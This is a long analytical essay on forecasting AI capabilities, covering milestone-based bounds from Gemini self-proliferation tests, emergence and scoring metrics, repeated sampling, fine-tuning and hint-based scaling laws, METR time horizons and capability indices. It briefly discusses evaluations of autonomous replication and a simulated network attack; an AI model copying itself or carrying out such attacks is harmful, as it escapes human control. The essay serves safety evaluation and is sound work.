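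The error is dangerous if the agent does better from its own states than from the prepared ones. It might work faster with its own code than with a stranger's, or have useful notes from an earlier stage. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how much such details can matter. They gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and measured how often the models answered the second correctly. The average was 36.2% when the prompt left out the first problem and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer, which the second didn't require. The instructions in the two prompts also differed, so the extra answer may not have caused the gain. But if the way an evaluator presents a state can move a success rate by 20 points, a milestone estimate that multiplies four such rates can be far off.

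The calculation can also be wrong when success at different milestones has a shared cause. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of finding a prompt that makes an agent pass every milestone, and the agent always fails without it. An evaluator who tests two milestones separately, with a new prompt each time, measures a 10% pass rate at each and multiplies them to get a 1% chance of passing both. The true chance is 10%, because a prompt that passes one milestone also passes the other. An improved harness or a leaked set of instructions could have the same effect.

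The assumption is safest when all the steps are alike and the agent needs nothing from its history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, in more than a million moves. Before the full run, the researchers estimated the success rate per move on a random sample of moves. The error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, so it was reasonable to plan a very long run from a small sample, but few tasks that worry safety evaluators are this uniform.

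### From the tested model to its successor

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra with the tools and prompts that Phuong and colleagues gave them. Even if every assumption behind it holds, it doesn't limit what the next model can do. A successor that passed each of the four milestones 60% of the time would complete 13% of its trials, and the earlier failures don't make such a successor unlikely. The bound is strong for the tested models because it multiplies the success rates of the four stages, but for the same reason, doubling the rate at each stage would make a model 16 times as likely to complete the task.

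*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the models, nevertheless calls its tests of dangerous capabilities an early warning system. It reports that agents based on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks. About a year and a half later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below human experts on average in tests of machine learning research, but that its best attempts beat the best expert solutions in two cases. This shows that a bound on one model may not stay useful for long, but not whether the newer model could complete "Implement paper", because the tasks were different.

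Each stage's success rate is more useful for forecasting than the product of those rates. Suppose two agents have each attempted each of a task's four stages ten times. Neither has ever passed the third stage or completed the whole task.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Complete success if stage 3 rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10.5% |
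| B | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.05% |

Repeated sampling of the whole task would give both agents a score of zero. The stage results show that agent A has one obstacle left, and that a model that overcame it would complete the task about one time in ten. Agent B needs to improve at every stage. Runs of the whole task can't reliably reveal this difference because they rarely reach the fourth stage. The average step count that AISI recorded on The Last Ones has the same weakness.

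Once evaluators know which stage an agent has never passed, they can concentrate further tests on it. If the four stages cost the same, 300 runs of the third stage cost as much as 75 complete runs. If agent A had a 1% chance of getting through that stage, the 300 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with only 15% for the 75 complete runs.

An expert's choices can help here too, even though the bit count is a poor estimate of probability. If the expert regularly finds a useful action among the model's 16 proposals, the model can already propose useful actions and needs to get better at choosing them. If none of the proposals ever helps, the model may lack a necessary skill, and it is harder to predict when a later model will have it.

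Some evaluations already report results for separate parts of a dangerous capability. The AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a benchmark that divides autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself and staying in operation without human help) into 20 families of tasks. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the families, but in only nine on their hardest variants. No model could perform every component. The families with low scores are the most useful ones to track in later models, but a high score doesn't show that a model is reliable. Because one success in ten attempts is enough, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has a pass@10 above 50%, yet at that rate it would almost never complete 15 stages in a row.

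A forecast requires successes at some stages. "Implement paper" had none, so its results can't show whether the two Gemini models faced one serious obstacle or four, or distinguish a fairly capable model from a much weaker one. An agent with a 5% chance of passing each milestone would fail all 40 runs 13% of the time, and an agent with a 0.2% chance would do so 92% of the time. The first agent would be almost 400,000 times as likely to complete a whole trial.

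Tracking a stage on which current models score zero also assumes that later models will have to go through it. In a third of the scavenger hunt runs that Højmark and colleagues recorded, the agent reached the answer without getting every milestone right. A more capable model may find a route the evaluator didn't list and could then complete the task while still scoring zero on the difficult stage. Evaluators can guard against this by continuing to do some full runs of the task, graded only on the outcome, alongside the milestone tests.

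## Predicting abilities before they appear: larger samples and fine-tuning

Milestone tests can support a forecast only if the current model passes some of the stages. An ability on which today's models score no better than chance is harder to forecast. Researchers have tried to forecast such abilities by comparing models of increasing size, because scores on some benchmarks stay at chance over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' scores is not enough to predict such an ability.

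The definition assumes that the smaller models lack the ability, but a score of zero can't establish that they do. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), claims of emergence rest on several assumptions that nobody has conclusively verified, including this one.

### All-or-nothing metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. If an answer counts only when every token is right, these chances multiply. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time would get a five-digit answer right 0.03% of the time. At 50% per digit the accuracy is 3%, at 80% it is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The weakest model would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions,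 although scoring each digit separately would show steady progress throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, an exact match or a right-or-wrong mark for multiple choice.

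This explains jumps on tasks with long exact answers, but the jumps can still be harmful. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks cares whether the whole attack succeeds, and that really can go from almost never to often. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

Some jumps in ability remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted partly trained models' scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, against their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. Scores were flat until the loss fell below a threshold, and then they rose. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. Schaeffer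 and colleagues had found that jumps in another model family disappeared under the Brier score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that the jump on MMLU remained under a continuous metric.

More recent work suggests that chance in training affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models' scores fell into distinct groups, even when error was measured on a continuous scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly, at a point in training that depended on the model's initial weights, and that larger models acquired them earlier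 and more often. When the researchers copied a learned attention pattern, which determines which previous tokens a model draws on, into a copy of the model saved earlier in training, the ability could appear there too.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, and the results on random seeds show another difficulty with using repeated sampling to predict abilities. Ten thousand attempts reveal a lot about one training run, but a second run of the same size might already have an ability the first lacks.

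### Sampling until a success

Schaeffer and colleagues detected small success rates by adding questions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead sampled more answers to each question. Their results are the best argument for using repeated sampling to forecast abilities. Their procedure, PassUntil, draws one answer at a time, checks it, and stops after r successes, where r is 1 or 2. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They capped K at 10,000 for HumanEval's programming problems and at 100,000 for the other tasks.

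Stopping at a success makes the estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator stops at the first success, the average estimate is 4.7%. Stopping at the second success and estimating the rate as 1/(K − 1) removes this bias, as long as the cap never ends sampling early.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on code and other text, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They expected the success rate to follow

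success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to the task. The formula follows from assuming that the loss on each token of the answer shrinks as a power of N. It implies that log(−log(success rate)) falls in a straight line against log N, so measurements on small models can be extended to a larger one.

They fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and predicted the success rate of the largest. One version fitted a single curve to the whole test, and the other fitted a curve to each problem and averaged the predictions. The table gives success rates per attempt, in percent.

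| Test | Training data | Actual | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize their HumanEval prediction, which was off by 0.05% of the true value, but it was the best of eight, and the others missed by 2% to 21%. Even those results are impressive for success rates this low. On Emoji Movie, for example, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, a user who tried each puzzle once would almost always have seen the largest model fail.

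The forecast covered only a small increase in scale, though. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and took about 2.5 times as much computing to train. For some individual problems, sampling the small models also produced too few successes to fit a curve, so Hu and colleagues used the probability the models gave to a known correct answer. On one HumanEval problem, the three smallest models had no recorded successes, and the next three had success rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. An evaluator who took 100 answers from the smallest model with a recorded success would have had a 6% chance of seeing one.

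Even 100,000 attempts per question sometimes produced no correct answer. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require inferring an unusual rule from four examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. In three of the tasks, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded. Each task had 20 questions, so one model failed up to two million times on a single task.

On the other five tasks, success grew faster than the law allows. Hu and colleagues only fitted curves to these tasks and did not predict a larger model's score. They prove that a chain of steps can't be the reason if each step follows the law, because the hardest step eventually slows the whole chain down. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one overtakes a worse one as models grow. They call their test of this idea superficial, but it describes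 a way for sampling to mislead even when it finds plenty of successes. Here is an invented example in which both methods follow the law exactly:

| Relative model size | Success by the crude method | Success by the better method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | practically nil |
| 10 | 0.09% | 2 in a billion |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 29% |

With 100,000 attempts at each of the two smaller sizes, an evaluator would see about 16 and 90 successes respectively, all from the crude method. The fitted curve would predict a 1.1% success rate for the largest model, which succeeds 29% of the time.

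To keep out lucky guesses, Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice tests and removed nine of 50 Emoji Movie puzzles whose answers were common words.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, further training on examples of the task, to detect early signs of ability in models that scored at chance. They found that fine-tuned models also stay near chance below some level of capability, but they start improving at a lower level than untuned models do, and more training examples lower it further. If this shift follows a regular pattern, an evaluator can measure it with several amounts of data and extrapolate back to almost none to estimate the level at which untuned models should start to succeed.

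They describe the rise with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here the loss is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and A is the slope once improvement begins. The bend is at E, the loss below which the ability appears. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fit the constants k, α and C together with A and B. To forecast the case without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt for the task.

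Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion model saved during training, none of which clearly beat chance without fine-tuning. They checked the forecast against the two larger models, which did clearly beat chance without it. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The table gives the error in E in nats, the unit of the loss. The researchers counted an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success.

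| Benchmark | Error, all data | Error without the last saved version | Error without the three smallest training sets | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.026 | 1.513 | 2.3 times |

With all the data, the law worked on all four benchmarks, but its CommonsenseQA forecast, the most accurate of the four, became useless after Snell and colleagues removed one saved version of the model. The figures for how far ahead the method works are somewhat overstated because they count the earliest forecast that succeeded, even though a GSM8K forecast based on slightly more training failed.

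The tolerance of 0.1 nats can amount to a large difference in model size. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the three LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability would appear 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no way to check the estimate. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats is a factor of nearly three in model size. The factor would be smaller for OpenLLaMA, because loss falls faster with size among small models.

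### What fine-tuning can reveal, and what it might teach

Fine-tuning can show how close a model is to having an ability when sampling can't. On a multiple-choice test, a model scoring at chance gets many answers right, but those answers aren't evidence of ability. If it beats chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, it can learn the task, and the number of examples it needed measures how close it was beforehand. On open-ended tasks, fine-tuning might raise the success rate from one in a million to one in twenty, which 100 attempts would easily detect.

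However, the APPS trial doesn't show that repeated sampling would have missed the ability. The LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems with only one answer per problem, and they might have solved many more with thousands of attempts, as Gemma-2B did. To show that fine-tuning anticipated something sampling could not, an evaluator would have to run those attempts too.

Snell and colleagues also leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or creates it. They found that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes only a restricted change to the weights, moved the bend on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did, even when LoRA was at its most restricted setting. Tuning an artificial prefix to the prompt didn't move it. This suggests that a small change to the model is enough, but a small change can still add new information. Some of the improvement is trivial, because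 a fine-tuned model can learn to always give the most common answer in the training data, which scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

Whether fine-tuning taught an ability or revealed it doesn't matter if an evaluator wants to know what a malicious user with the same data could do. It does matter when the question is whether the untuned model nearly had the ability, which a success after fine-tuning doesn't settle. Snell and colleagues' forecast avoids part of this problem by extrapolating back to almost no data, but it still depends on the combined effect of fine-tuning data and model scale following the same pattern beyond the tested models.

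The method needs many training runs and a supply of solved examples. For an offensive cyber task, someone would have to write or collect a few hundred working solutions, which may be expensive and is itself a hazard. Small training sets turned out to be essential on two of the four benchmarks, so a single large fine-tuning run is no substitute. (The staged training that taught the Manufactoria puzzles required no solutions, but it did require a score for partial progress.)

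Snell and colleagues also tested the law within one model family at a time. It correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different data, would improve on MMLU earlier than the first, but only after they refitted it to that series. They warn that the law may not transfer to models with a different architecture or training method.

### Hints instead of training

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct successor to both methods. It treats extra attempts and fine-tuning as two ways of making a test easier by degrees, and proposes another, which is to show the model part of a correct solution. One version reveals the beginning of the solution, and another reveals all of it except a random share of its words. In a third, a stronger model that has read the solution influences each token the tested model writes. None of these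 changes the tested model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from the test.

They fit one curve to model scale and the amount of help together:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute or parameter count, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, B is its lower end, and F is a floor for models that are only guessing. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

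The best result comes from Delphi, a series of open models trained by one recipe at twelve levels of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three percentage points. They used only models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute, with help from the stronger model. A curve fitted to the same small models' scores without help gave a forecast 13 points too low. Those scores were between 0.5% and 2%, so repeated sampling would have found some correct answers. But always giving the most common answer does at least as well, so those correct answers would have been almost no evidence of mathematical ability.

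van Adrichem and colleagues also forecast the scores of four families of finished models, from the Qwen and Gemma series, on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Counting Delphi, they made 19 forecasts by averaging the two kinds of written hint, and 17 of them beat the ordinary curve for the largest model. They report that hints also did better than extra attempts used in the same way. This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on repeated sampling alone, although it concerns forecasts of average accuracy and not a list of the problems a later model will solve.

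There are reasons to expect worse results in practice. On Delphi, one kind of written hint made forecasts too low and the other made them too high, so their errors happened to cancel in the average. The 19 forecasts leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained several copies of most Delphi models with different random seeds. When they used only one copy at each level of compute, the average error of their best method rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. A developer who can afford only one training run at each level would face the larger error.

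Their work also shows that pass@k with many attempts can rank weak models differently than average accuracy does. They ranked seven models that correctly answered between 1.7% and 3.0% of a set of Humanity's Last Exam questions. At five attempts, the ranking by pass@k agreed fairly well with the ranking by average accuracy (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 means the same order). At 50 attempts, the correlation was 0.05, about what chance would give. An evaluator's choice of which model to watch could therefore depend on the number of attempts.

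### Reasoning models and agents

These methods have worked best when the larger model is essentially the same as the smaller ones but trained with more compute. Hu and colleagues trained their models with one recipe, Snell and colleagues used a single model family for each fit, and van Adrichem and colleagues forecast larger members of a family from smaller ones. None of these tests shows what happens when a developer adds reinforcement learning for reasoning or changes the pretraining data. Such a change can shift the whole curve, as it may have done between the two generations of Qwen models in Ran and colleagues' physics study. A forecaster who expects such changes can use trends across many developers' models, as *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does for agents.

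Both older methods have further problems with agents. Snell and colleagues expected fine-tuning to work less well on tasks that combine many skills. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, explains why repeated sampling works poorly for coding agents. Many base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants or agents, can't reliably write a tool call in the right format, so they fail the whole task regardless of their coding ability. Developers routinely fix this formatting problem in later training.

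The researchers therefore tested base models against the recorded trajectories of successful trained agents. All three tests ranked ten base models in close agreement with their trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. This is encouraging because the tests anticipate the result of agent training without running it. But ranking the models doesn't predict whether any of them will cross a particular threshold.

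An evaluator could adapt the hint method to agents by replaying part of a successful trajectory and letting the model finish the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose this but have not tried it. It would amount to a milestone test from a prepared state and would depend on the same transport assumption. If no agent has completed the task, a person would have to supply the trajectory.

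## Time horizons, capability indices and ARC-AGI-3: forecasts from trends across models

A trend across many developers' models already reflects past changes in training, so a forecaster can extend it without predicting each new change. The trend can also cover tasks that every current model fails, but only if the forecaster has a measure of difficulty that applies to both easy and hard tasks. The rate of progress has to be estimated from the easy tasks, because those are the only ones on which models succeed.

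### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with automatic checks. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which is the same as

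chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them.

With β = 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has a 6% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If its successors double the horizon four times, the chance rises to 11%, 20%, 33% and then 50%. A forecaster can therefore predict when models will succeed at 16-hour tasks before seeing any succeed, provided the horizon keeps growing at the same rate and the time a task takes humans remains a good guide to its difficulty.

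These percentages are averages, and success rates can vary widely between tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. It reported that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six failures in six attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so more attempts might have solved some of the tasks it always failed. A horizon forecast predicts the share of attempts that will succeed on tasks of a given length, but not which tasks a later model will solve.

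### The forecast from early 2025

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at four months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026.

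METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. The table shows what a forecaster would have expected by extending each trend.

| Starting point and doubling time | Horizon expected in March 2026 | 16 hours expected in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025), seven months | 3.6 hours | June 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025), four months | 9.5 hours | June 2026 |
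| OpenAI's o3 (110 minutes, April 2025), four months | 12 hours | May 2026 |

The forecast from the seven-month trend was at least 15 months late, while the forecast from the four-month trend was only two or three months late. The latter error could be larger, because METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. In early 2025 the faster rate was based on about a year of data, so a cautious forecaster had good reason to prefer the slower one.

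The forecast still depends heavily on which period the trend is fitted to. On METR's revised data, the time horizon's doubling time is 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 4, 7 or 17 in a year.

METR also revised its measurements. In the January revision, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. By April, GPT-5's estimated horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours.

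For the strongest models, the statistical uncertainty is much larger than these revisions. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, which is about 15 months of growth at one doubling every four months. METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result is good evidence that the forecast of a doubling every seven months was too slow, but it can't show whether growth was still accelerating.

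Even an accurate horizon can poorly predict performance on a single task. AISI estimated that its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 1, Claude Opus 4.6 should have finished about 38% of its attempts, but it finished none of ten, which would happen less than 1% of the time. At the low end of the horizon's confidence interval, the expected rate falls to 20%, and ten failures would be unsurprising. The attack may also have been harder for AI agents than software tasks of the same length. The trend and the average step count both correctly suggested that complete runs were close, but the trend could not be used to tell how close they were on this network.

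### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

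If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's time horizon is 5.3 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. Astra came out about 18 months later, so the doubling time was around three and a half months. On the seven-month trend, models would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, and errors in them could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

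METR also added tasks that require judgement and that no program can grade. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But Faisal reports that the ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" for every model of a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and shown no progress. METR has so few tasks of this kind that it has little basis for forecasting when a model will produce a design its staff would use.

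Agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's published records of AI use. Naam estimates that agents can complete tasks of up to nine minutes with 80% reliability inside Google, and up to 16 minutes inside OpenAI after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's time horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

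That conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's data, the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% by the autumn. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives the following rough horizons:

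| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each curve has only two points, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they delegate, so the exact values deserve little weight. But an evaluator should choose the threshold to suit the risk, because an attacker who can keep trying only needs an agent that succeeds occasionally, while a company that wants to leave its agents unsupervised needs one that rarely fails.

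### How a capability index combines benchmarks

Time horizons require someone to time or estimate human work. A capability index instead infers difficulty from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

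where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Because adding the same amount to every C and D would change nothing, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, and they fix the unit by setting its slope to 1.

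The benchmarks only need to overlap. Two early models may both score zero on FrontierMath, but if their scores differ on easier benchmarks, the index can still distinguish them and place both on the same scale as models that solve FrontierMath problems. The index therefore uses information that failed attempts at FrontierMath would not provide, however many were made.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's 50% horizon:

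horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. Adding seven months of growth at 0.55 units a year raises the estimate to about ten hours for March 2026, which is close to the four-month forecasts and again below METR's result for Mythos Preview.

The method is weakest on benchmarks that current models almost entirely fail. Suppose the best model scores 1%. If the slope α is 2, the benchmark's difficulty is 2.3 units above the model's capability, and at the usual rate of progress a model will reach 50% in just over four years. If the slope is 4, the gap is half as large and takes about two years to close. A single score of 1% is equally consistent with both slopes. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most of those scores lie on the flat, low part of the curve.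 If so, the forecast dates will tend to be too late for the tasks on which sampling finds no successes.

Models with the same index score can also differ on particular tasks. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Before using the index to forecast one dangerous skill, an evaluator should therefore check whether it predicts past scores on similar tasks.

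### Forecasts that missed the reasoning models

Extrapolating a trend works only as long as the trend's causes persist. Ho and colleagues tested this by forecasting as if it were September 2024, when OpenAI was introducing its first reasoning models. A straight line fitted to the earlier record-setting models slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst possible one for a forecaster, so the typical error should be smaller.

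A small error in forecasting the capability index can mean a large error in forecasting task length. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the index's whole history, the slope rose from 0.352 units a year to 0.689 in April 2024. A forecast that kept the older slope would have been about 0.34 units too low after one year. By their conversion from index units to task length, the actual time horizon would then be three and a half times the forecast.

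The estimated change came some months before the first reasoning models, so the new training method may not fully explain it. Evaluators also can't easily rely on the index to detect such changes as they happen. Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a simulated doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

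A very different method also failed on the reasoning models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether an evaluator can predict a new model's ability on hard problems by reading its solutions to easy ones. The researchers had a language model judge compare pairs of correct solutions by different models. They calibrated its verdicts on models from one half-year and predicted the ability of models from the next. The judge saw only problems that the three strongest older models had all solved, so the new models' scores on those problems couldn't reveal their ability.

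This method worked well for models released from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that every new model would match the average older one. The error didn't grow when the new model was much stronger than the older ones. The advantage was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, where repeated sampling of long tasks is most expensive.

For mathematics in early 2025, however, the judges badly underestimated the new reasoning models. Their average squared error was 6.20 for the five models with reasoning training and 0.24 for the three without it. They placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the study's ability scale. Under the simplest model used for such scales, a problem that the judges' estimate gave a 10% chance of being solved would actually have had a 48% to 69% chance. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error,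 but it was still far higher than for the other models. With only eight models, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss.

The method could therefore handle a more capable model of a familiar kind but not one that reached its answers differently. The drivers of progress may be changing again. Naam reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judges that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If AI systems are speeding up the research, a straight line fitted to earlier years will again give forecasts that are too low.

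### ARC-AGI-3: a jump without a break in the trend

Scores on a single benchmark can jump even while general progress stays steady. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026 and reported a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard test.

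General progress over those six months was close to normal. Epoch AI estimates that its index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' method but uses a different scale, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At either rate, the index rises seven or eight points in half a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so this rise would correspond to about one and a half doublings. On METR's curve with β = 1, going from a 0.5% chance of success to 62.7% takes more than eight doublings.

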